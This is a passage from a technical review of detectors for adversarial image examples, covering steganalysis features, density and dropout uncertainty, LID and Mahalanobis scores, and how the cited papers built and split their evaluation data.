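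Liu and colleagues used two standard sets of measurements from steganalysis. SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix) records how likely each difference between neighbouring pixels is to follow the two differences before it. It counts only differences from −3 to 3, so three in a row have 7³ = 343 possible combinations. It keeps one set of 343 for horizontal and vertical neighbours and another for diagonal ones, which makes 686 numbers per image. The much larger spatial rich model (SRM) predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 ways and summarises the errors in 34,671 numbers. A combination of linear classifiers, not a neural network, then labels the image clean or adversarial.

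They took 40,000 ImageNet photographs and made one adversarial version of each against VGG16, again without removing failed attacks. They trained a separate detector for each attack. The table gives the share of images that each method labelled correctly, with ε on the 0-to-255 scale:

| Attack | SPAM, clean | SPAM, attacked | SRM, clean | SRM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 94.9% | 94.3% | 97.6% | 97.9% |
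| FGSM, ε = 8 | 97.1% | 97.1% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| BIM, ε = 2 | 94.0% | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 69.6% | 67.8% | 88.1% | 90.9% |

Neither method uses any information about the classifier, so the FGSM results show that its perturbations can be recognised as noise, whatever their effect on a network. Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, which looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that fools the classifier, changes the SPAM measurements much less.

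Liu and colleagues improved both methods by giving more weight to pixels where the classifier's gradient is large, reasoning that an attack is more likely to change them. For SPAM, this raised the share of FGSM images caught at ε = 2 from 94.3% to 97.0%. Their reasoning doesn't fit FGSM, which changes pixels with large and small gradients by the same amount. The weighting may help because it adds information about the classifier, which the original measurements lack.

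Liu and colleagues report that their method works less well on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose small images contain fewer neighbouring pixels to measure. Still, a very simple test that uses no attacked images for training can detect large perturbations of MNIST digits. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018), Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues predicted each pixel as half the sum of its four direct neighbours minus a quarter of the sum of its four diagonal ones. They then averaged the prediction errors over the digit, giving less weight to areas where pixel values vary a lot, and flagged the digit if the average exceeded the highest value among 50,000 clean training digits.

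Schöttle and colleagues tested the detector on PGD attacks against an ordinary network. It caught none of the attacked digits at ε = 0.05, 53% at 0.1, 98% at 0.15 and all from 0.2 upwards, and it never flagged a clean test digit. Attacks against an adversarially trained network were much harder to detect, and the detector caught only 5% at ε = 0.3. Schöttle and colleagues found that these attacks changed larger areas uniformly, so each altered pixel still resembled its neighbours.

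MNIST also gives detectors a cue that photographs don't, because the background of a clean digit is pure black and FGSM turns part of it grey. A detector that only looks for grey in the background would get a nearly perfect score on FGSM digits without learning anything useful about other images. Wiyatno and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner used this artefact to explain why another early detector did well on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10.

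The off-sheet and steganalysis accounts could both be partly right, but they predict different responses to random noise. A detector that has learned the texture of FGSM should also flag an image whose pixels are randomly moved up or down by ε, because the differences between neighbouring pixels change by the same amounts. One that has learned the directions towards class boundaries should rarely flag such an image. The three 2017 studies described here did not test their detectors this way, though other researchers added noisy images as a control.

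If a detector depends on a regular texture, an attacker can try to remove that texture. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, used steganographic techniques for hiding messages to make adversarial perturbations harder to detect statistically. Developers can respond by varying the texture in the training data. *Detecting Adversarial Data via Perturbation Forgery* (2024) describes a detector trained on artificial perturbations so that it can recognise attacks absent from its training data. These perturbations are made by altering the distribution of the noise and confining some of it to scattered parts of the image.

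## A detector that added noisy images as a control

A detector trained only on clean and attacked images can score well by flagging anything unusual, including harmless grain in a photo taken in poor light. Testing it on clean and attacked images can't reveal this, because every disturbed image in the test is an attack. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, pointed out that nobody yet knew how Metzen's middle-layer detector would respond to random noise. For their own detector, they made a randomly noisy copy of every image and labeled it, like the original, as not an attack. To score well, the detector had to flag the attacks and let both the clean and noisy images through.

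### Density and dropout uncertainty

The detector computes two numbers from the protected classifier and does not use the pixels directly. Both numbers are based on the idea that an attack moves an image off the low-dimensional surface on which real images lie.

The first number is a kernel density. The classifier's last hidden layer turns an image x into a list of activations, φ(x). If the classifier predicts class t, the density compares φ(x) with the activations of the training images of that class, X_t. Up to a constant, it is

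$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \varphi(x)-\varphi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A training image at distance σ contributes 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance 2σ contributes 0.02. If an attack makes the classifier label a cat as a dog, the formula compares the picture's activations with those of real dog images, and the density is low if they aren't similar. The detector would miss an attack that produced activations very close to those of real dog images, which is why Feinman and colleagues wanted a second measurement.

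That measurement uses dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends. Feinman and colleagues left it on and ran each image through the classifier T = 50 times, which gave 50 slightly different lists of scores. The uncertainty is the variance of each class's score over the runs, averaged over the C classes:

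$$U(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_{i,c}^{\,2} - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_{i,c}\Big)^{2}\right]$$

If a class scores 0.9 on every run, its variance is 0. If it scores 0.9 on half the runs and 0.3 on the other half, its variance is 0.09.

Logistic regression joins the two. After rescaling the uncertainty and the logarithm of the density to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (z_U and z_K), the detector estimates the probability of an attack as

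$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a z_U + b z_K + c)}}$$

Training fits only the three constants a, b and c. For most attacks, one would expect a to be positive and b to be negative, since attacked images tend to have higher uncertainty and lower density.

### Results with noise in the negative class

Feinman and colleagues tested the detector on four attacks, with two versions of BIM. BIM-A stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, and BIM-B continues for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. The table gives the ROC-AUC in percent:

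| Images | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini and Wagner | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.6 | 97.2 | 82.1 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.2 | 81.1 | 95.4 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 85.5 |
| SVHN | 89.0 | 82.1 | 99.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.2 |

The paper's headline range of 85% to 93% comes from the last column. On FGSM alone the CIFAR-10 detector did much worse, at 72.2%.

These figures partly show whether the detectors can distinguish attacks from other disturbances. The negative class holds equal numbers of clean and noisy images, so the overall ROC-AUC is the average of the ROC-AUCs for separating attacked images from clean ones and from noisy ones. A detector that flagged every disturbance but couldn't distinguish noise from an attack would score 100% on the first and 50% on the second, or 75% overall. The MNIST detector scored 90.6% on FGSM, well above 75%. Even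 if it separated attacked from clean digits perfectly, it must have scored at least 81% at separating attacked from noisy ones. By the same arithmetic, the SVHN detector must have scored at least 78%.

On CIFAR-10, where the detector's result falls below 75%, Feinman and colleagues also compared each attacked image with its original and its noisy copy. The FGSM image had higher uncertainty than the original in 74.7% of cases and than the noisy copy in 68.2%. It had lower density than the original in 70.1% of cases and than the noisy copy in 69.6%. The two measurements therefore separate FGSM images from noisy ones almost as well as from clean ones, though not very well in either case, so the low result is not due to the detector confusing FGSM with noise.

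The same comparison shows that adversarial images can have lower uncertainty than their originals. Only 4.0% of the BIM-B images from CIFAR-10 had higher uncertainty, probably because the attack had pushed them so far into the wrong class that switching off units hardly changed the model's output. Their density was lower than that of the originals in 98.8% of cases, so a detector trained on BIM-B could still catch them.

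### Which images they kept

Feinman and colleagues attacked only images that the classifier got right, because an attacker has no reason to alter an image that is already misclassified. Their published code, *detecting adversarial samples*, reaches the same result in a different order. It attacks every test image, makes a noisy copy of each, and then drops all three versions of any image whose original the classifier got wrong. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier's accuracy was 82.6%, this leaves about 8,260 images, each in three versions.

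The code does not filter the attacked versions this way, so failed attacks stay in and count as adversarial. Few attacks failed in these experiments. Under FGSM, the classifiers' accuracy was 7.0% on CIFAR-10, 5.9% on MNIST and 3.3% on SVHN. Removing these failures as well would have left a clean, a noisy and a successfully attacked version of each remaining image.

The code also keeps noisy images that the classifier misclassifies. The SVHN classifier's accuracy was 92.2% on normal images and 79.2% on noisy ones, so noise alone must have caused mistakes on at least 14% of the images that had passed the filter. These images are correctly labeled "not an attack", so a detector that reacts to the classifier's mistakes will be marked wrong for flagging them.

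The paper and the code differ on how the detector was trained. According to the paper, the logistic regression was trained on original and attacked images from the training set, which would mean that noisy images appeared only in the test. The code includes noisy images in training, and it fits and scores the detector on the same test images. The detector has only three constants to fit and nearly 25,000 images to fit them on, so overfitting can't have raised the CIFAR-10 score by much. A developer who reuses the code with many more features would need a separate test set.

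In both versions, the detector trains on the same attacks it has to detect. The abstract's description of the method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm" is therefore true only of the two measurements, not of the logistic regression that weighs them.

### Matching the noise to the attack

For FGSM and BIM, Feinman and colleagues added Gaussian noise and chose its strength so that the average L2 norm equalled the attack's. The code contains the values, on the 0-to-1 scale:

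| Images | ε for FGSM | Average L2 norm of the attack | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.30 | 6.22 | 0.310 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 2.74 | 0.050 |
| SVHN | 0.13 | 7.08 | 0.132 |

Clipping shrinks the perturbation, so its size has to be measured rather than calculated from ε. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.30 would give an L2 norm of 8.4, but clipping in the black background brought the average down to 6.2. JSMA and this study's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack change only some of the pixels, so for those two the researchers made the noisy images by setting the same number of randomly chosen pixels to an extreme value.

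The noise matches the FGSM perturbation only in L2 norm. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 changes about a third of the CIFAR-10 values by more than 0.05 and the rest by less, whereas FGSM changes values by equal amounts. A detector that works on pixels could use this difference to tell attacked images from noisy ones. This is less of a concern here because both measurements come from the classifier's later layers. A stricter control would move each pixel up or down by ε at random, as Goodfellow and colleagues did when they compared noise with adversarial training.

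### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, kept the noisy images but replaced the two measurements. They argued that density can miss an attack, because a normal image and an attacked one may have the same number of neighbours at the same average distance. They instead measured how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

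On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours, and in a solid it takes in eight times as many. The growth rate therefore gives an estimate of the number of dimensions in which the data spread out around the point. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

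Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of about 1.7. Four at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5, because LID is higher when most neighbours are near the outer edge, as they are in a space with many dimensions. Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to have a higher LID because an attack can move an image in any direction, and its new neighbours are likely to come from several classes.

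Their detector computes one LID for each layer of the classifier from the distances between activations, and feeds these values to a logistic regression. To save time, it looks for neighbours among only 100 clean images. The CIFAR-10 network has 26 layers by their count, so the detector has 26 features.

Like Feinman, Ma and colleagues discarded every test image that the classifier got wrong. They used 80% of the rest to train the detector and 20% to test it, with equal numbers of normal, noisy and attacked images. Their published code, *lid adversarial subspace detection* (Ma, 2018), applies this filter but, like Feinman's code, doesn't remove failed attacks before computing the features. According to the paper, each noisy image has a perturbation the same size as its attacked counterpart's, but the code uses a single noise strength for each dataset and attack, tuned by hand to match on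 average.

Trained and tested on FGSM, the LID detector scored 96.9% on MNIST, 82.4% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN. Feinman's two measurements together reached 82.4%, 70.4% and 86.9% in the same tests. Ma and colleagues then trained detectors on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 and tested them on other attacks:

| Measurement | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
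| Density | 64.9 | 69.2 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 91.2 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 70.5 | 81.7 | 2.7 | 86.8 | 91.3 |
| LID | 82.4 | 82.3 | 91.6 | 89.9 | 93.3 |

The 2.7% is far worse than guessing. The detector had learned from FGSM to treat high uncertainty as a sign of an attack, but BIM-B images produce less uncertainty than clean ones, so it ranked nearly all of them as less likely to be attacks than the clean images. Reversing its scores would have given 97.3%.

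The LID detector did better on three of the attacks it wasn't trained on than on FGSM itself. Ma and colleagues concluded that different attacks produce regions with similar dimensional properties. Another possible reason is that the noise in the control images matches the attack in size, so a smaller attack comes with less noisy negatives. In Ma's code, the noise for CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 0.050 for FGSM but only 0.007 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which leaves the noisy images almost clean and makes them easier to tell from adversarial ones. This can't explain every result, because the noise for BIM-B is nearly as strong as for FGSM.

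Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, soon found that LID was ineffective at detecting adversarial examples made against one network and given to another. They tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Black-box attackers often rely on such transferred images.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an image's activations f(x) lie from the nearest class average. They computed the average activations μ_c of each class from the training images, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how much the activations vary and which of them vary together. The score is

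$$M(x) = \max_{c}\; -\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose activations typically vary by 2 in one direction and by 0.1 in another. A deviation of 2 in the first direction adds (2/2)² = 1 to the squared distance, while a deviation of 0.5 in the second adds (0.5/0.1)² = 25. Euclidean distance would treat the first deviation as the larger one.

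Lee and colleagues justified the formula by showing that if each class's activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. However, a softmax classifier's activations may be distributed differently. As a check, they labelled each image with the class whose average activations were nearest, and got about the same accuracy as the classifier.

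The detector improves the score in two ways. It computes M at several layers and combines the values using weights from a logistic regression. Before measuring M, it also moves the image a small step along the sign of the gradient of M, towards the nearest class. This reverses the FGSM step to make the image look more normal, which better separates normal from abnormal inputs.

For attacks, Lee and colleagues used 10% of the test images to train the logistic regression and the other 90% to test it. The training set again contained normal, noisy and attacked images, but in describing the setup they don't give the size of the noise or explain how they handled misclassified originals and failed attacks. The second omission matters most for SVHN, where one of their classifiers still got 56% of the FGSM images right. The reported ROC-AUC of 99.9% could be for a set of "adversarial" images that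 mostly failed to fool the classifier, or for a set less than half that size with the failed attacks removed.

| Detector | Originals the classifier got wrong | Failed attacks | Size of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | dropped | kept | average L2 norm of the attack |
| Ma and colleagues | dropped | kept | average L2 norm of the attack |
| Lee and colleagues | no stated rule | no stated rule | not stated |

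Lee and colleagues also trained detectors on FGSM examples and tested them on other attacks. The table shows their results for a 34-layer ResNet. The rows labelled "density" combine Feinman's kernel density with the classifier's highest softmax score instead of dropout uncertainty, so they don't fully test the 2017 detector.

| Images | Score | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
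| CIFAR-10 | Density | 83.5 | 16.2 | 76.8 | 56.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 99.7 | 95.4 | 71.9 | 77.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 99.9 | 98.9 | 78.1 | 93.9 |
| SVHN | Density | 82.7 | 43.2 | 84.3 | 67.9 |
| SVHN | LID | 97.9 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 76.6 |
| SVHN | Mahalanobis | 99.6 | 95.4 | 72.2 | 86.7 |

Across two networks and three datasets, the Mahalanobis detector scored highest in 17 of the 18 tests on unfamiliar attacks. The exception was DeepFool on SVHN, where density scored higher. FGSM was a good substitute for BIM as training data, lowering the ResNet detectors' scores by less than two points, but a poor one for DeepFool. Training on DeepFool itself would have raised the Mahalanobis score from 78.1% to 91.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.2% to 95.7% on SVHN.

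The paper's introduction overstates one result. It reports that the CIFAR-10 detector catches 95.8% of Carlini and Wagner attacks when it passes 95% of normal images. In the results table, 95.8% is the ROC-AUC, a different measure on which scores are usually higher.

Unlike the other two groups, Lee and colleagues wanted a score that also reacts to images unrelated to the classifier's task. In one experiment they tuned the CIFAR-10 ResNet's detector on only clean and FGSM images, then tested it on house numbers from SVHN. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it flagged 75.8% of them, though none was an attack. Such a detector is useful to an operator who wants to refuse all strange inputs, but its flags aren't evidence of an attacker. Adding noisy images to the training set doesn't change this much, because it trains the detector to ignore one kind of harmless disturbance but not blur, compression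 or unfamiliar subjects.

### As baselines in 2026

Recent papers still discuss all three detectors. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), on prompts designed to get around a language model's safeguards, describes Mahalanobis distance as a standard score for detecting adversarial examples and builds a new defence on it. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) lists all three detectors among methods that use rules of thumb without guarantees and that adaptive attackers easily break.

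Anyone comparing a new detector with these scores has to check how the baseline was run. Ma and colleagues reported 82.4% for LID on FGSM images from CIFAR-10, while Lee and colleagues reported 98.2% and 99.7% for it on their two networks. The networks and attack strengths differed, and the negative class apparently did too. Lee and colleagues describe testing on normal and attacked images and mention noisy ones only in training. A detector that separated attacked from clean images perfectly but scored 65% against noisy ones would get about 100% in a test without noisy images and 82% in a test with them.

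## Pairing successful attacks with correctly classified originals

Feinman et al. and Ma et al. dropped images that the classifier got wrong before any attack, but they kept failed attacks and labelled them adversarial. A stricter design also removes the failed attacks, so each remaining pair contains a correctly classified original and a successful attack on it.

### The procedure

Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, describe most of the procedure, and other groups have added precautions about rounding and splitting:

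1. Run the protected classifier on labelled images from outside its training set, and keep those it gets right.
2. Apply FGSM to each one at the chosen ε, clip the result to the valid range and round it to whole pixel values.
3. Run the classifier on the results and keep only those it now gets wrong.
4. Add the original of each remaining image.
5. Label the originals 0 and the adversarial examples 1.
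6. Divide the pairs into training and test sets, with both members of a pair on the same side.

Harder and colleagues started from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their classifier classified 83.26% of them correctly, and FGSM at ε = 0.03 fooled it on 95.9% of those, leaving about 7,985 pairs. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the rates were 72.10% and 76.2%, leaving about 5,490 pairs.

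Using only originals that the classifier labels correctly excludes errors that the attack didn't cause. If the classifier already mistakes a picture of a cat for a dog, it will probably mistake the altered picture for a dog too, and a check that looks only for wrong answers would count that as a successful attack. Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2019) discarded such images in *Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection* because they could produce "false adversaries".

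Removing failed attacks ensures that the label "adversarial" always refers to an input that the classifier gets wrong. In *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, Steinberg and Munro (2021) used FGSM at ε = 3/255 to attack only the 9,195 CIFAR-10 images that their classifier got right, but they kept the failed attacks. The attack succeeded on 78.87% of the images, so the classifier still got about 1,940 of the "adversarial" images right. Steinberg and Munro noted that the effect of this on the FGSM results needed further study.

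Adding only the originals of successful attacks makes the two classes equal in size. Without that balance, a detector can reach high accuracy by always choosing the larger class. In *Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations*, Nguyen, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2019) kept only successful attacks but used twelve attacks on each original, so their test set had 600 normal images and 3,124 adversarial ones. Their best detector had an accuracy of 94.2%, but always answering "adversarial" would have given 83.9%.

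A detector's threshold can be chosen without using the balanced set. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses a test set that is half clean and half adversarial, but sets the threshold on a separate set of clean images to target a false-positive rate of 2%.

### What pairing hides from the detector

Pairing also prevents the detector from using an image's content as a clue, as Metzen's one-to-one data did. Pairing does this without removing the content, whereas Liu and colleagues' steganalysis detector filters out much of it before measuring anything.

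Pairing matters because attacks succeed more often on some kinds of input than on others. In *Extending XReason* (2025), an attack on a classifier that sorts network traffic into normal and malicious changed the result for 66.8% of the samples originally classified as malicious, but only 13.4% of those classified as normal. As a result, 72% of the successful adversarial examples came from samples originally classified as malicious, which made up only 35% of the test set.

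If a developer combined these successful examples with an equal number of randomly drawn clean samples, a detector could score about 69% by flagging everything that resembles malicious traffic, without recognising any perturbation. With matched pairs, the same rule would score 50%, because it would flag both members of a pair or neither.

However, the classifier's output still differs within every pair, which can create a new shortcut in a two-class task. If the original is malicious in 72% of the pairs, the classifier labels 72% of the adversarial examples normal, but only 28% of the originals. A detector that receives the classifier's output can reach 72% accuracy by flagging everything labeled normal. Using the same number of pairs from each class removes this shortcut.

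### A worked count

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 images, a classifier with 92% accuracy labels 9,200 correctly, and these qualify for the attack. If FGSM succeeds on 60% of them, this gives 5,520 pairs. An 80/20 split puts 4,416 pairs (8,832 images) in the training set and 1,104 pairs (2,208 images) in the test set.

The table compares this set with two less careful ones made from the same images:

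| Data | Clean images | Labelled adversarial | Harmless "adversarial" images | Score for always answering "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 5,520 | 5,520 | 0 | 50% |
| Successful attacks and all clean images | 10,000 | 5,520 | 0 | 64.4% |
| All attacks on correct images, with originals | 9,200 | 9,200 | 3,680 (40%) | 50% |

The unfiltered set in the last row lowers a detector's accuracy for ignoring harmless images, although it looks balanced. A detector that flagged every successful attack and nothing else would score 100% on the matched pairs but 80% on the unfiltered set, where it would miss 3,680 images labelled adversarial. A detector that recognised the FGSM texture, whether or not the attack succeeded, could score 100% on both.

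The developer can also keep the 3,680 failed attacks as a third group and report separately how many of them the detector flags, as Xu and colleagues did.

### Keeping pairs together

Data leakage occurs when information about the test set reaches a model during training. If the developer shuffles the 11,040 images and splits them individually, about 80% of the test images will have their partner in the training set. Many test scenes will then also appear in the training data, so the detector's score may not reflect how well it would do on new scenes.

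Leakage usually inflates scores, but it can also lower them when each original has one adversarial version. A detector that gives each test image the label of the most similar training image would be wrong about most test images whose partners are in the training set, because the partner is usually the most similar image and always has the opposite label. This would happen even if the detector did well on new scenes.

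Leakage is more likely to help a detector when each original has several attacked versions. The BIM and PGD versions of a photograph resemble each other and have the same label, so a detector that has memorised one can recognise the other. All versions of an original should therefore stay on the same side of the split, whatever the attack or ε.

Steinberg and Munro repeated their experiment with 100 random splits, always keeping each pair together. Nguyen and colleagues also prevented originals and their adversarial versions from overlapping across the training, development and test sets. *AEGIS* (2026), which uses five attacks per original, splits the pictures before attacking them, so the adversarial images for training come from the training pictures and those for evaluation only from the test pictures.

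Even after a correct split, the two images in a pair are not independent. The 1,104 test pairs in the worked example contain 2,208 images but only 1,104 scenes, so a margin of error should be calculated from the pairs.

### A detector for tissue images

*Topological safeguard for evasion attack interpreting the neural networks' behavior* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector built for a classifier that sorts pictures of breast tissue into cancer and non-cancer. In the classifier, VGG16 extracts features from the picture, and a small fully connected network uses them to choose a class. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a version of the classifier with a different activation function classified 85.1% of the test images correctly.

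The detector reads the activations in the fully connected part and treats them as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Each neuron receives five numbers:

- its impact, which compares its activation with the average activation coming into it
- its influence, which is 1 if it is among the strongest neurons that together supply up to half of their layer's activation, and otherwise 0
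- the share of its inputs that are not zero
- two specialisation scores, one per class, which record how often it is among the ten most active neurons in its layer for images of that class

A graph convolutional network then combines each neuron's numbers with those of the neurons connected to it, and further layers use the result to classify the input as clean or adversarial.

The researchers attacked the classifier's test images with FGSM, BIM and PGD and trained a separate detector on each attack. The FGSM data consisted of 9,489 adversarial images and their 9,489 originals. Of each kind, 7,591 went into training and 1,898 into the test. The researchers also ran three older detectors on their data: Ma's LID, Feinman's combination of density and dropout uncertainty, and one based on natural scene statistics (NSS), which measures regularities in the pixels that attacks disturb. The table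 gives accuracy:

| Attack | Pairs | Graph detector | NSS | Density and uncertainty | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9,489 | 88.32% | 80.76% | 72.77% | 67.65% |
| BIM | 9,378 | 96.90% | 80.28% | 79.49% | 68.30% |
| PGD | 8,087 | 95.73% | 81.42% | 77.01% | 68.58% |

A fourth detector, trained and tested on all three attacks together, scored 92.19%. Using only the influence attribute, which shows which neurons dominate each layer, gave nearly the same result, 91.31%.

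*Topological Safeguard for Evasion Attack Interpreting the Neural Networks' Behavior* (Echeberria-Barrio, 2025), a set of slides for a talk, compares the graph detector with an ordinary neural network that ignores the connections. The ordinary network scored 81.40% on FGSM, about seven points below the graph detector. Echeberria-Barrio attributes the difference to the graph structure, but the ordinary network had only one hidden layer, so part of the difference may come from the graph detector's extra layers.

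#### Did the researchers remove failed attacks?

The 2024 paper does not mention removing failed attacks. Its definitions assume that the classifier labels the original image correctly, which suggests that misclassified originals were filtered out, but its description of the experiment includes no check on the attacked versions.

The counts suggest that the researchers kept only successful attacks. The slides give success rates of 93.78% for BIM, 80.87% for PGD and 47.44% for FGSM, all at ε = 5/255. If 10,000 images were attacked, the first two rates would produce exactly 9,378 and 8,087 successes, which are the numbers in the datasets. The FGSM count fits 20,000 attacked images, since 47.44% of 20,000 is 9,488 and the dataset has 9,489, a difference explained by rounding. These matches would be very unlikely if the datasets included failed attacks. But neither the paper nor the slides state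 the rule, so anyone repeating the experiment has to infer it.

#### How far to trust the scores

The PGD training set has 6,470 originals and 6,469 adversarial images, and the test set has 1,617 and 1,618, so at least one pair must be split between the two sets. Dividing the images at random within each label would produce these counts and also separate many other pairs.

The effect on the single-attack scores could go either way. The combined dataset has a further risk because it joins the three sets of originals. If the attacks started from the same pictures, some originals appear two or three times, and copies could end up in both the training and test sets. There is no sign that this raised the combined detector's score much, since its 92.19% is below the three separate detectors' average of 93.5%, weighted by dataset size.

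The researchers also report each detector's accuracy at the point in training when its loss was lowest, and the losses they list are for the test images. Choosing the stopping point this way slightly inflates the reported accuracy. A separate development set, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used, would avoid this.

It is also unclear whether the detector benefited from the two-class shortcut, because the researchers do not report the pairs by class. The detector's input comes from the fully connected part of the classifier, including the output layer, so it includes the class the classifier chose. If FGSM fooled the classifier more often on cancer images than on non-cancer images, or the reverse, that class would have helped the detector distinguish attacks from originals.

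The slides overstate the precision of one other result, the detector's reduction of FGSM's success rate from 47.44% to 5.54%. The 5.54% is 47.44% multiplied by the detector's 11.68% error rate, which includes false alarms on clean images as well as missed attacks. The success rate could be anywhere from zero, if all the errors were false alarms, to 11.1%, if they were all missed attacks and the detector therefore missed 23.4% of attacks.

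FGSM was the hardest of the three attacks for the tissue detector to detect, which Echeberria-Barrio attributes to the attack being less refined. Harder and colleagues found the opposite with a detector that uses only the frequencies in an image's pixels, which scored 98.1% on FGSM and 93.5% on BIM. FGSM leaves a strong texture in the pixels, but the tissue detector uses only the last layers of the classifier, where Metzen also found FGSM harder to detect.

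### An unfiltered set for comparison

Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier*, trained a detector on 8,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and their 8,000 adversarial versions, and tested it on another 2,000 of each. They kept each original in the same set as its adversarial version, but they don't describe filtering out misclassified originals or failed attacks.

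Most of their FGSM images probably did not cause an error. At ε = 8/255, the protected classifier still classified 55.7% of the 10,000 attacked test images correctly. It had misclassified 4.8% of the clean images, so between 39.5% and 44.3% of the attacked images were successful adversarial examples.

This makes their FGSM result hard to interpret. The detector compares the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one, on the theory that they will disagree about an attacked image. When FGSM fails, the ordinary classifier still gives the right answer, so the two may not disagree. The detector's accuracy on FGSM was 74.0%, compared with 99.0% for Lee's Mahalanobis detector. Flagging exactly the images that the ordinary classifier got wrong would have scored about 70%. The low score may therefore be due as much to the labels as to the detector.

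Osakabe and colleagues attributed the result to the weakness of FGSM and argued that detecting strong attacks matters more because weak ones rarely do serious damage. Their PGD results support that explanation, since the detector scored 99.9% under PGD, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 10.0%. Testing the detector on only the successful FGSM images would show whether it also catches the weak attacks that do cause harm.

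### How epsilon selects the images

Under this procedure, ε determines both how much the attack changes an image and which images enter the dataset. At ε = 0.03, for instance, neither the four-feature example from the 2014 section nor its original would enter the dataset. A small ε therefore selects mostly originals that were already close to a decision boundary, and these originals also make up the clean half of the dataset.

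With a larger ε, the set of successful attacks includes more typical images. If two detectors were trained on Inkawhich's MNIST digits, one at ε = 0.10 and the other at 0.30, their training sets would differ in both the original images and the perturbation strength, so either could explain a difference in their scores. To isolate the effect of perturbation strength, a developer can restrict both sets to digits on which both attacks succeeded.

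The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. On the tissue images, all three attacks used ε = 5/255, but BIM succeeded about twice as often as FGSM. The FGSM detector was therefore probably tested on images on which the classifier was easier to fool, and part of the gap between 88.32% and 96.90% could come from the choice of images.

The effect of ε levels off as it increases, as in Kurakin's ImageNet tests. In *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019) attacked a classifier of ships, aircraft and other objects relevant to naval surveillance. Its accuracy on 1,162 unseen images dropped by about 49.5% at ε = 0.05 and by 75% at ε = 0.3. They chose ε = 0.01 to develop their detector, which rotates an image slightly and checks whether the classifier's confidence changes.

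Like Metzen's group, Harder and colleagues note that a larger ε makes attacks more successful and easier to detect. A high detection score therefore means little without the value of ε and the number of pairs that ε produced.

The definition of success also affects how many images qualify. Nguyen and colleagues counted an FGSM attack on ImageNet as successful only if the classifier's original answer was no longer among its five highest-scoring classes. Between 379 and 509 of every 1,000 images met this condition, depending on the network. More would have qualified if only the top answer had to change.

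Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, increased the distortion of each image until the classifier made a mistake, rather than using a fixed ε. FGSM succeeded on every image in samples of 500 from MNIST and 500 from CIFAR-10. This method keeps images that a small fixed ε would exclude, but every adversarial example then sits just past a decision boundary.

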